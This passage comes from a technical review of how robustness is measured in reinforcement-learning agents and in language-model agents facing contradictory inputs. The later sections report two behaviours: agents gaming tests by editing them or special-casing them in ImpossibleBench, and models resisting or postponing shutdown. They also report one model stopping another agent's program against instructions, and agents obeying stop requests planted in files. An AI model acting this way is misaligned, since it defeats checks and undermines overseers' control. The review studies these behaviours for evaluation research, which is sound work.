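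| Akgül and colleagues | No explicit model of state changes | 19 control tasks and a grid world | Speed and return don't measure robustness |

Tuning affected the agents' behavior in the foraging task. When Hodson and colleagues gave the agents' preferences more weight, both active inference agents often ignored the hill and guessed the season. When the agents could survive for 30 steps without a resource, all of them guessed at first. The DR-FREE rover comparison used a small arena, and the main competing method was poorly tuned.

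A fair test would give a reward maximiser the same model as the active inference agent, or the same data to learn one from, with equal computation and tuning effort. Researchers would then change the environment in ways the model does not account for. Cooper and Velasquez came close to this when they gave both planners the same wrong sensor accuracies, and the advantage of expected free energy on Diagnosis largely disappeared.

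Removing one component at a time would also help. The frozen lake comparison lacks a reward maximiser with the two-state belief, and the foraging comparison lacks a Bayes-adaptive agent that reinterprets its earlier observations. If either agent matched active inference, the framework's objective would not explain the advantage.

### Beliefs, curiosity and caution

An agent might be more robust because it keeps a belief, because it values information, or because it guards against the worst case. Reinforcement learning agents can do all three, as the belief-based planners, information bonuses and adversarial training in earlier sections show. Standard active inference does not guard against the worst case, so DR-FREE adds that protection.

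Some protection against a worst case can come from an unexpected source. In 2021, Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning solves some robust problems even though nothing in its training refers to an adversary. Their result is easiest to see for a single choice between actions. Suppose that the true rewards r̃ may differ from the rewards r used in training, as long as

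$$\ln\sum_a \exp\big[r(a)-\tilde r(a)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

The lowest expected reward that an adversary can then impose on a policy π is

$$\min_{\tilde r}\ \mathbb E_\pi[\tilde r]=\mathbb E_\pi[r]+H[\pi]-\varepsilon$$

Since ε is a constant, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy is also the policy with the best worst case.

Suppose that two actions each earned 1 in training and ε is 0.69. A policy that always picks the same action has zero entropy, so it can guarantee only 0.31. A policy that tosses a coin has an entropy of 0.69, so it can guarantee 1. The predictable policy does worse because the adversary can lower the reward for the action it always takes. But to lower one reward by 0.5, the adversary must raise the other by at least 1.05, so these guarantees do not cover a fault that makes both actions worse.

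Eysenbach and Levine used a modified reward to prove a lower bound on the worst-case return when the environment's response to actions changes. After training simulated robots to push an object, they also put an obstacle in the way. The standard policy had learned one route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned several and often went around it. They don't claim that theirs is the best robust method. Varied behaviour is also little help if every route depends on the same faulty sensor.

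If Akgül and colleagues' derivation is right, active inference agents with the entropy term could share some of this protection. In their experiments, however, adding random noise to the actions gave better results than the entropy term. The proof doesn't automatically extend to that change, so an agent tuned for higher returns may have lost a guarantee its original objective provided.

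## Which experiments and measures separate robust from brittle agents?

Suppose an engineer tests two drones in five wind strengths, from still air to a gale. One drone scores 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60. The other scores 100 in the first four conditions and 0 in the gale. The first drone is robust to wind in this range and the second is brittle. Both average 80, so only their worst scores, 60 and 0, reveal the difference. Without the gale, the brittle drone would have scored higher on both measures.

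### Setting up the test

An agent that keeps learning during a test may recover only because it has learned something new, so the engineer should turn off learning first. In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested simulated piano-playing hands, but they plotted the reward at intervals during training. One of their disturbances was noise in the reward, which can affect an agent only while it is learning. Their curves therefore seem to show how well an agent learns in a disturbed environment, not how well a trained agent copes with one.

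The engineer then changes one factor at a time, so that a drop in the score has one likely cause. Testing each factor at several magnitudes shows whether the score collapses suddenly. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen and colleagues made gravity 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% stronger or weaker for simulated walking robots.

How often the disturbance changes also matters. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides over 60 tasks in which disturbances can change at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. Suppose a position sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Averaging 100 readings of a fixed position reduces the error to about 1 cm if it changes independently at every step, but doesn't help if the error stays the same for the whole episode.

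Two factors can do more damage together than their separate effects suggest. For factors A and B, the interaction is

$$I=S_{AB}-S_A-S_B+S_0$$

where S₀ is the undisturbed score. If a delay alone and a heavy load alone each lower the score from 100 to 80, but both together lower it to 30, the interaction is −30. In *OmniPiano*, Xu and colleagues added noise to the observations, then to the rewards, actions, gravity and starting positions of the hands. The performance of the standard algorithm PPO fell as they added more. But they added the factors in a single order, so the results don't show which ones interact. Testing every combination of five factors would take 32 conditions.

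Comparing two agents takes fewer episodes if both face the same ones, with identical starting positions and gusts of wind. An easy episode then raises both agents' scores, and its effect largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 30, and the two agents' scores on the same episode have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 19 with paired episodes and 42 without, so an unpaired test needs five times as many episodes for the same accuracy.

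Running more episodes measures one trained agent more precisely, but judging a training method requires training several agents with different random seeds. If the test includes an attacker, the attacker should adapt to the finished agent. KataGo's repeated defeats showed that an agent can resist the attacks it trained on and still lose to a new one.

### Turning scores into measures

Different tasks have different reward scales, so Chen and colleagues convert an average return R into a normalised score:

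$$S=100\,\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

Each task has two fixed reference returns. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, these are −20.27 for random behaviour and 3,234.3 for an expert policy, so a return of 1,607 becomes a score of 50.

If a disturbance has size ε, the share of nominal performance that the agent retains is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{S(\varepsilon)}{S(0)}$$

This ratio can be meaningless for raw returns. If the reward is minus the distance to a goal, a fall from −2 to −4 gives a ratio of 2, as if performance had doubled. For one reaching task in *RobustRLlib*, the reference returns are −8.42 and 0. If these are set to scores of 0 and 100, the agent falls from 76 to 52 and retains 69%. Retention can also make weak agents look good. An agent that falls from 20 to 18 retains 90%, while one that falls from 90 to 60 retains 67% but still scores over three times as much.

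Two other measures focus on the bad outcomes. The worst case W is the lowest score in the set E of tested disturbances. The tail average T is the mean of the lowest k of n scores, where k is a chosen share α of n:

$$W=\min_{\varepsilon\in E}S(\varepsilon),\qquad T_\alpha=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}S_{(i)},\quad k=\alpha n$$

Here S₍₁₎ is the lowest score, S₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on. The tail average, also known as conditional value at risk, depends less on a single unlucky result than the worst case does, but if α is large, it can mask a rare catastrophic failure.

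*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness as the area under the curve of success against disturbance size, divided by the largest size tested. The study tested a simulated human body with 416 muscles on 22 tasks, with five levels of noise, including zero, in its actions, observations and muscle strength. The table gives this and the other measures for the two drones.

| Measure | Gradual decline | Sudden collapse |
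|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80 |
| Normalised area under the curve | 80 | 87.5 |
| Retained in the gale | 60% | 0% |
| Worst case | 60 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 40% | 65 | 50 |
| Largest drop between neighbouring strengths | 10 | 100 |

The area gives the two end points of the curve half the weight of the other points, so here the brittle drone gets the higher score. An engineer who uses the area should also show the curve. But a flat curve isn't necessarily a good sign. In *MSK-Bench*, a controller that imitates recorded human movement failed to climb stairs at every disturbance size, including zero.

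### Measuring behaviour and beliefs

An engineer can also measure how much a false observation õ changes the agent's action probabilities, averaged over T recorded steps:

$$\Delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t),\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde o_t)\big)$$

Measuring how much an agent's actions change on recorded observations doesn't require running the robot. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (2026) uses a similar measure for each frame, then checks task success in 20 runs. The runs are necessary because recorded observations don't respond to the agent's new actions, so the frame-by-frame measure misses errors that build up. Some changes in action are also desirable, such as a robot slowing down when its camera fails.

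If an agent has explicit beliefs, calibration measures whether its confidence matches its accuracy. The engineer sorts N beliefs into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence p̄ₖ in each group with the share fₖ that turned out to be right:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\bar p_k-f_k\big|$$

Here nₖ is the number of beliefs in group k. The Tiger agent that believed its hearing was 95% accurate was 99.7% confident when it opened a door but right 97.0% of the time, a calibration error of 2.7 percentage points. An agent that always gives each door 50% has no calibration error, but its beliefs don't indicate where the tiger is. The Brier score accounts for this. It is the average of (b − y)², where b is the belief that the tiger is on the left and y is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. The uninformed agent scores 0.25, while an agent that is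 97% confident and right 97% of the time scores about 0.03. Neither measure applies directly to a policy without explicit beliefs, because its action probabilities aren't probabilities of states of the world.

After a fault at time t₀, the time to detect it and the time to recover are

$$D=t_{\text{alarm}}-t_0,\qquad R=\min\{\tau\ge0:\ S_{t_0+u}\ge0.9\,S_0\ \text{for all}\ u\ge\tau\}$$

where S here is performance at each moment, and 0.9 is one reasonable threshold. The robot arm with the frozen encoder had a detection time of 60 milliseconds. A detector that always sounds the alarm has a detection time of zero, so the false-alarm rate belongs beside this number. Average recovery times can mislead if they leave out failed runs. An agent that recovers within one second in 10% of runs and crashes in the rest would appear to beat one that always recovers within three seconds.

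### RobustRLlib's comparison of 23 algorithms

*RobustRLlib* contains six standard algorithms and 17 robust ones, two of which also include a safety constraint. Chen and colleagues used 273 perturbation configurations, though they didn't test every algorithm in every configuration. The main comparison covered 20 algorithms in 220 configurations of walking, handling, navigation and driving tasks. For each algorithm and task, they trained policies with five seeds, froze the policies and ran 20 paired episodes per condition.

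The robust methods scored on average 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest of four disturbance levels, and 5.1 points more at the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the robust methods protect less against stronger disturbances, because the gap would also halve if both groups lost half their scores.

The disturbance levels also differ between tasks. For a simulated reaching arm, the mildest level multiplies motor strength by 0.4, the next two by 0.2 and 0.1, and the strongest by 2, so doubling the strength counts as a larger disturbance than cutting it to a tenth.

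Some of the robust methods' advantage came from the learning algorithms they were built on. Chen and colleagues compared each family of robust methods with the average of the standard methods, and individual robust methods with their underlying algorithms. The second comparison covers fewer methods because some have no such counterpart. "Offline" methods learn only from recorded data, while "online" methods interact with the environment.

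| Family | Gain over the standard average | Gain over the underlying algorithm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Online, modified learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Online, varied training environments | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, modified learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, modified data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, generated future experience | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

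Methods that generate future experience have the largest gain over the standard average, but their gain over the underlying algorithm could be zero. The gain of 5.5 for online methods with a modified learning rule may partly come from extra training. ATLA (the adversarial method from earlier sections) and its variant with memory and a penalty on action changes trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept these training lengths because the original ATLA experiments had used them.

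One way to vary the training environment is domain randomisation, which gives the robot slightly different physics in each training episode. In the walking tasks, it varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength between 90% and 110% of normal. The mildest test used exactly 90% and 110%, so only the stronger tests went beyond that range.

A smaller set of 44 configurations, all using Hopper, compared different kinds of disturbance. Among online methods, domain randomisation combined with the algorithm SAC did best on changed physics, its intended target, and on delays. ATLA with memory and the penalty did best on false observations, its intended target, and on disturbed actions. Overall, though, Chen and colleagues found a method's target an unreliable guide to its performance. The best offline method varied with the kind of disturbance. These rankings could be different on another robot.

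They then combined disturbances and tested the strongest online method, ATLA with memory and the penalty, and the strongest offline method, RORL. Both fell below half of their nominal scores. Changes to the physics lowered scores the most. On Hopper, command delays alone cut the score by about two thirds, though they lasted only 8 to 16 milliseconds. On a robot arm that pushes objects, moving the goal by 25 cm cut the score by about a quarter.

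The combined test on the arm took its settings from an earlier study of transfer from simulation to real robots. These settings allowed the arm's parts to be up to 32 times heavier and the damping in its joints to be up to 1,800 times stronger. Some of these conditions may be too extreme for any policy to do well. An engineer could check by training a new agent in each condition and using its score to estimate what is possible.

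### Good performance with unsafe behaviour

In another *RobustRLlib* test, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer by more than 30 cm under 14 changed conditions, such as different friction or delayed commands. Chen and colleagues also measured how far the arm strained against the limits of its joints, and set a safety budget for each episode. Domain randomisation with PPO and SPiDR, a method that penalises actions with uncertain safety outcomes, both had a 99.6% success rate. But SPiDR stayed within the safety budget in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation exceeded it in every episode.

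The training objective for domain randomisation had no safety limit, so the agent may have exceeded the budget even without a disturbance. The result shows that task success can be a poor guide to safety, but it doesn't show that the disturbances caused the unsafe behaviour. This test used three training seeds, not five.

The last *RobustRLlib* test used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned to put a battery into a computer mouse with two simulated arms. The model retained 0.95 of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 0.33 under the strongest image blur. The blur changed the image by 13%, while a change in brightness altered the image seven times as much and did almost no harm. The size of a change in the input is therefore a poor measure of how much it harms performance.

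These numbers measure how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not whether they inserted the battery. The comparison between gravity and blur also depends on how strongly the tests applied each disturbance. Data from a real robot can help in choosing realistic strengths. The real robot's commands arrived 83 milliseconds late, which corresponded to the second of the four levels in the test.

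### Statistical traps

Averages over different kinds of tasks depend on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. Ou and colleagues tested DynSyn-SAC and DepRL, two methods for controlling the simulated body. The first five result columns in this table give percentages or areas scaled from 0 to 100.

| Method | Balance, 6 tasks | Locomotion, 6 tasks | Interaction, 10 tasks | Success, all 22 | Robustness area |
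|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynSyn-SAC | 57.33 | 81.33 | 31.20 | 52.00 | 41.59 |
| DepRL | 50.33 | 41.33 | 51.40 | 48.36 | 43.67 |

DynSyn-SAC has a higher average success rate than DepRL but a lower robustness score. Adding four more interaction tasks with the same average results as the existing ones would put DepRL slightly ahead on success rate too. DepRL succeeded at least once on all 22 tasks, while DynSyn-SAC never succeeded on six of them.

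With only a few training seeds, chance can produce what looks like a difference between methods. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the averages looked like results from two different algorithms.

Running more episodes per agent does little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from training only a few agents. Suppose trained agents' average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each agent's scores across episodes have a standard deviation of 20. With five agents, the standard error of the overall average is 4.9 points at 20 episodes each and still 4.5 at 1,000. A comparison of two such methods would usually miss a real difference of 5 points. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2.5 would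 take nearly 40 agents per method at 20 episodes each.

Chen and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the five seeds within each method and task 10,000 times. This rightly treats the trained agent as the unit of evidence, but resampling can't reveal a kind of failure that none of the five agents had. For one method on one task, resampling also gives an interval roughly a third narrower than the usual formula for small samples. Averaging over many methods and tasks reduces this difference.

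In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean for summarizing results. It leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs, which makes it a stable measure of typical performance, but it can discard the failures that matter in a robustness test.

An agent's lowest measured score tends to understate its worst-case performance. Suppose an agent is equally good in 22 conditions, and each measured score has a standard error of 5. The lowest of the 22 scores will be about 10 points too low on average, by chance. The engineer should therefore find the worst condition with one set of episodes and measure it again with another.

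Weak attacks can make an agent look robust. The observation attack in *RobustRLlib* searches for an input that changes the policy's output, but it requires a feed-forward network. ATLA with memory uses a recurrent network, so its lead on false observations should be confirmed with an attack designed for agents with memory. Robust Gymnasium includes a language-model attacker that reads the task description and suggests a false state. A policy that withstands this attacker could still fail against one trained to defeat that policy.

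In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences for image classifiers by designing an attack for each one. A few checks can expose a weak attack. An attack should reduce performance more than random noise of the same size does, and allowing it larger changes or more computing time shouldn't make it less effective. If an attack can replace the whole observation and the agent still performs well on a task that requires observations, the attack probably isn't working.

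### Testing contradiction separately

RobustRLlib, Robust Gymnasium, *MSK-Bench* and *OmniPiano* don't vary contradiction between sources as a separate factor. Adding noise to one sensor can make it disagree with another, but it also gives the agent less information overall, so either could explain a drop in performance. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* comes closer by corrupting sensors that a robot does or doesn't need for a movement, but it doesn't test disagreement between two credible sensors. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) creates conflicts between images and sounds, but for a classifier that doesn't act.

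Tests of language-model agents offer a better design. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), existing code contradicts either four or all ten of the written rules, which varies the number of contradictions without changing the number of rules. A similar test for control agents could use a variation of the Tiger problem.

The agent has two microphones, each 85% accurate, and hears five growls through each. In every game, six of the ten growls seem to come from the left and four from the right. The agent can open a door for the usual payoffs or leave and receive 0. Before choosing, it can look through a window that shows the tiger's side with 99% accuracy, which subtracts 5 from its payoff.

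The experimenter varies conflict by changing how the ten growls are divided between the microphones. If each microphone records three growls from the left and two from the right, their readings agree. If one records five from the left and none from the right, and the other records one from the left and four from the right, their readings conflict. To introduce model error, the experimenter gives each microphone a 5% chance of having its wires reversed, but never reverses both at once. The agent's model or training included only correct wiring. The table shows what an agent that knew the true rules would do.

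| Growls at each microphone (left–right) | Wiring | Correct belief that the tiger is on the left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 and 3–2 | Always correct | 97% | Open the right-hand door |
| 5–0 and 1–4 | Always correct | 97% | Open the right-hand door |
| 3–2 and 3–2 | Sometimes reversed | 95% | Open the right-hand door |
| 5–0 and 1–4 | Sometimes reversed | 52% | Look through the window |

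To test the effect of ambiguity, the experimenter repeats all four conditions with ten extra growls that are recognisably muffled and equally likely to sound as if they come from the left or the right. These growls carry no information about the tiger, so the correct beliefs and choices stay the same. The experimenter generates many games by the true rules and keeps those with the required counts, so that the tiger is on the left as often as the correct belief predicts. In half of the games, the experimenter also swaps left with right and one microphone with the other, so that a preference for one side doesn't affect the results.

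An agent that assumes its microphones are wired correctly assigns 97% probability to "left" in every condition. When the microphones contradict each other and their wires may be reversed, it opens the right-hand door and loses 42.5 on average. Looking through the window first would earn 3.9. The contradiction makes it 95% likely that one microphone is faulty but doesn't show which one, so the agent needs to look. *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts* (2026) similarly separates the decision to obtain a missing source from the decision not to answer. An agent that quit the game would avoid the loss but miss the 3.9 it could earn by looking.

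If an agent makes more mistakes when the microphones disagree even though the wiring is always correct, it may be relying too much on one microphone or on the latest growls. If only muffled growls make it perform worse, it may have trouble ignoring useless information or remembering earlier growls. If it fails only when the microphones disagree and the wiring may be faulty, it isn't using the disagreement as evidence against its model. The experimenter can then tell the agent about the possible faults or include them in its training. If the agent still fails, the problem is more likely to be its inference, learning or planning than missing information.

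An agent could also pass the hardest condition by looking through the window whenever the microphones disagree. This caution reduces its reward by about 2.1 per game when the wiring is always correct, a loss the experimenter would miss without testing that condition.

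## How do language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning handle contradictory instructions and evidence?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads text and takes actions, such as editing a file or searching a database. Its observations include the user's request, the results of its earlier actions, and any documents or tests it opens.

These sources can contradict one another in ways that a robot's sensors can't. When two microphones give conflicting readings about the tiger, both readings concern the same fact, so an agent can weigh them by their accuracy. But when a user's request conflicts with a line in a file over what the agent should do, the agent also has to work out whose instruction takes priority, since even an accurate document may have no authority to give orders.

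### How reward enters the training

Developers first train a language model to predict text and usually to imitate good answers. They then let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. One common algorithm for this last stage is GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the reward rᵢ of each attempt with the rest of the group:

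$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success has an A of 1. If only one succeeds, its A is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success most strongly, however the agent achieved it.

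This is a problem if the program that checks the attempts is wrong, because an agent that satisfies the faulty check gets the reward over one that does what the user asked. In CoinRun the reward never distinguished the coin from the wall, but a faulty check favours the wrong cue.

### Tools that mislead or fail

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on choosing and calling software tools. They took 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks and disturbed them in 22 ways, grouped by the parts of a POMDP. Its hidden state is what the user wants, how each tool really works, and whether the services behind the tools are running.

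Observation perturbations misspelt words in the request, or reworded the request or the tool descriptions. Action perturbations added a wrong tool, often with the same name as the right one. Transition perturbations returned an error after the agent's first call to test whether it would try again. Reward perturbations changed the cost and speed information in the tool list. "Reward" is a loose label here, since these changes affect what the agent reads. In the typical failure, the model relied on a tool name that suggested efficiency, even though the tool's description listed a higher cost.

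Changes to the wording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in every model. Extra tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, errors by about 30, and misleading tool information by about 40. The tests with extra tools and misleading information left out one of the five source benchmarks, so those drops may partly reflect a different mix of tasks. Larger models did better on the undisturbed tasks, but their accuracy didn't reliably fall less when the tasks were disturbed.

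The clearest evidence about reinforcement learning comes from four versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows their accuracy, calculated from the drops that Zhou and colleagues report.

| Training | Undisturbed | Changed wording | Extra tools | Misleading tool information | Error after first call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction training only | 60.8% | 59.4% | 41.3% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
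| Plus imitation of correct calls | 59.8% | 57.9% | 41.4% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, clean tasks | 63.8% | 61.8% | 49.5% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, varied tasks | 64.3% | 63.4% | 49.6% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Imitation almost eliminated the model's ability to recover from an error. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks reduced that ability only slightly, as it did in the other two models for which Zhou and colleagues tested both versions. These differences of 1 to 5 points could be due to chance. Other training recipes on larger models gave mixed results.

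For the last row, Zhou and colleagues used domain randomisation, replacing the clean tasks with disturbed ones. They left errors out of this training, so they were surprised that recovery improved by about 9 points over the version trained on clean tasks. The gain over the original model is only 4 points, so about half of the 9-point gain may have restored an ability that the clean training had weakened.

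The improvement in handling misleading tool information came mainly from training on it. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on changed wording and extra tools, accuracy on misleading information rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When they included misleading information in a training set of the same size, accuracy rose to 30.3%.

The model trained on varied tasks also became more persistent. In 240 cases it made no second call after an error, down from 380, but in 462 cases it made a wrong second call, up from 428. The scoring gives full credit for a correct retry and none for stopping, which is appropriate when the error is a timeout. If the error is a lack of authorisation, telling the user may be better, but the agent would get no credit for it.

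### When the tests contradict the specification

A programming task usually has a written specification and tests that check whether the program meets it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the two contradict each other. In one task, the specification implies that a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions give the specification priority, so an agent that passes the tests has violated the specification, which Zhong and colleagues call cheating.

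A "one-off" change to a test makes a single expected answer wrong. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different answer for the same input. GPT-5 passed the tests 76% of the time on one-off versions of SWE-bench, a set of real repairs to open-source software, and 2.9% of the time on one-off versions of LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems.

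Passing the conflicting version is stronger evidence of deliberate evasion. An agent given one odd test might conclude in good faith that the specification was imprecise, but no ordinary function returns two different outputs for the same input. The agents that passed had usually edited the tests or written code that handled the tests as a special case. The table gives rates for conflicting versions of the SWE-bench tasks.

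| Model | Strict wording | Looser wording | Strict wording, with an option to stop and flag the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | A much smaller fall |

The looser wording asked the agent to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. The strict wording also told it to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the specification. The wording mattered far more on the shorter problems, where GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with the looser wording to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. None of the wordings significantly changed performance on the original, solvable problems.

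The option to flag a task probably worked so well with the OpenAI models because they otherwise had no useful way to stop. Without it, an agent that reported the contradiction received another message that its program had failed. Letting agents resubmit after such feedback raised average success on the solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

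Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate almost to zero but made agents worse at the solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but left the other shortcuts open. Using another language model to detect cheating was less reliable. It caught 86% to 89% of cases on the shorter problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the monitor classified a violation of the specification as legitimate because the agent had justified it as "backward compatibility".

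These rates describe models from 2025, and they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Zhong and colleagues didn't test each model before and after that training. More capable models generally cheated more, but not always, since the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

### Why did some models not comply with shutdown?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a US organisation that tests AI systems, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer it was running on. Some models didn't allow the shutdown. Palisade suggested that these models might be developing a "survival drive" (TRT World, 2025).

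Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that unclear instructions explained the model's behavior. The model had been told to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, but not which instruction took priority. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the model knew | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
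| A shutdown might come, and it should allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The model also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. If a survival drive were the main cause, the threat of replacement should have had some effect.

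The 7% in the first row overstates the problem because the Google DeepMind team counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the finished answers first. Palisade counted only successful interference with the shutdown, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

Palisade also tried clarifying its instructions, but TRT World reports that Grok 4 and o3 still resisted. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in their own test and found it less effective than their own. This supports their view that small differences in wording matter, but developers also can't assume an instruction will work because it sounds clear. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* summarises an essay by the psychologist Peter Marshall, who considers it an open question why some resistance remained.

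The two sides disagreed less about the cause of the behaviour than the phrase "survival drive" suggests. A member of Palisade has written that it came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. The two sides disagreed more about how worrying that is. If one sentence in the instructions can make shutdown the priority, developers have a simple remedy. But an agent with almost any task has a reason to avoid being stopped, and developers can't write a sentence for every situation in which this might lead to harm.

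Ambiguity also explains only why the model was in doubt, not why it favoured the maths. Suppose that an agent gains 1 by finishing if the user wanted the task to come first, and loses 10 by continuing if the user wanted the shutdown to come first. If p is the probability that the shutdown comes first, continuing is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p)\times 1>p\times 10,\qquad\text{that is, } p<\tfrac{1}{11}$$

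Such an agent would stop unless it was at least 91% sure that the task came first. Gemini's behaviour in the first row suggests that it either gave much less weight to stopping or took the message for part of the puzzle, as its written reasoning sometimes suggested. Training that rewards finished tasks is one plausible reason for giving less weight to stopping, but these experiments didn't vary the training.

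The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports a similar pattern in a 2026 model. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't allow shutdown in 39% of tests when it received only a warning, and in 2% when it was instructed to allow shutdown. In a different test, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

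### Who sent the request?

In the 2025 tests, it was unclear which instruction took priority. In deployment, it may also be unclear whether an instruction is genuine, because anyone who can edit a file the agent reads can write "stop" in it.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and asked seven 2026 models to respond. The recordings came from SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench (tasks that agents carry out by typing commands) and real conversations with developers. In the main runs, the agent could ask for a check of the sender's digital signature before deciding. This resembles looking through the window in the Tiger problem, except that checking carries no penalty.

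Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. In a third test, they planted a stop request in the files and query results that the agent read, and the agent was supposed to ignore it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Obeyed a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
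| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to obey planted ones. Qwen never obeyed a planted request, but it ignored nearly half of the genuine ones. Gemini would rank near the top and Qwen last in a test with only genuine requests, and their order would reverse in a test with only planted ones. The planted requests all used one wording, which agents nearly always obeyed when they received it directly, so other wordings might fool fewer agents.

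The signature check seems to have reduced this problem for most models, but the main runs also differed in having a named trusted operator, explicit options for answering and a reminder that the agent could check. Any of these may have helped.

Agents sometimes failed to stop even after confirming that the shutdown request was genuine. In the developer conversations, these cases made up 61% of the failures to stop, but less than 1% of all responses. In one case, Kimi checked a request and then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work. Agents called the request suspicious more often on Terminal-Bench, but few of those that did so checked it.

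The wording of the request could also make agents less likely to stop. One version said that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must stop at once. Without the signature check, this wording produced the most failures, 21% on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench. In the main runs, Kimi treated the same message as a reason to apply its repair before the budget ran out.

### Documents that disagree

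Retrieved documents can disagree because one is out of date or false, or because they describe different people with the same name. An agent should reject a false document, but it should report both answers if two people share the name. In 2025 Han Wang, Archiki Prasad and colleagues built a set of questions paired with documents that included such conflicts as well as irrelevant material. Llama 3.3 70B gave exactly the right answers to only about a third of the questions.

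A document can also contradict what the model learned in training. In 2024 Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six models documents with altered facts. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's false one more than 60% of the time, though less often when the false value was far from the truth. Similarly, a robot gives less weight to extreme readings when its sensor model has heavy tails.

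Earlier text that makes no factual claim can still override an instruction. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (2026) tests instructions that conflict with a pattern in the preceding text. Every model tested could switch from following the instruction to continuing the pattern, although some kept following the instruction much longer than others. Reasoning before answering delayed the switch, and a warning about the pattern helped, but neither prevented it.

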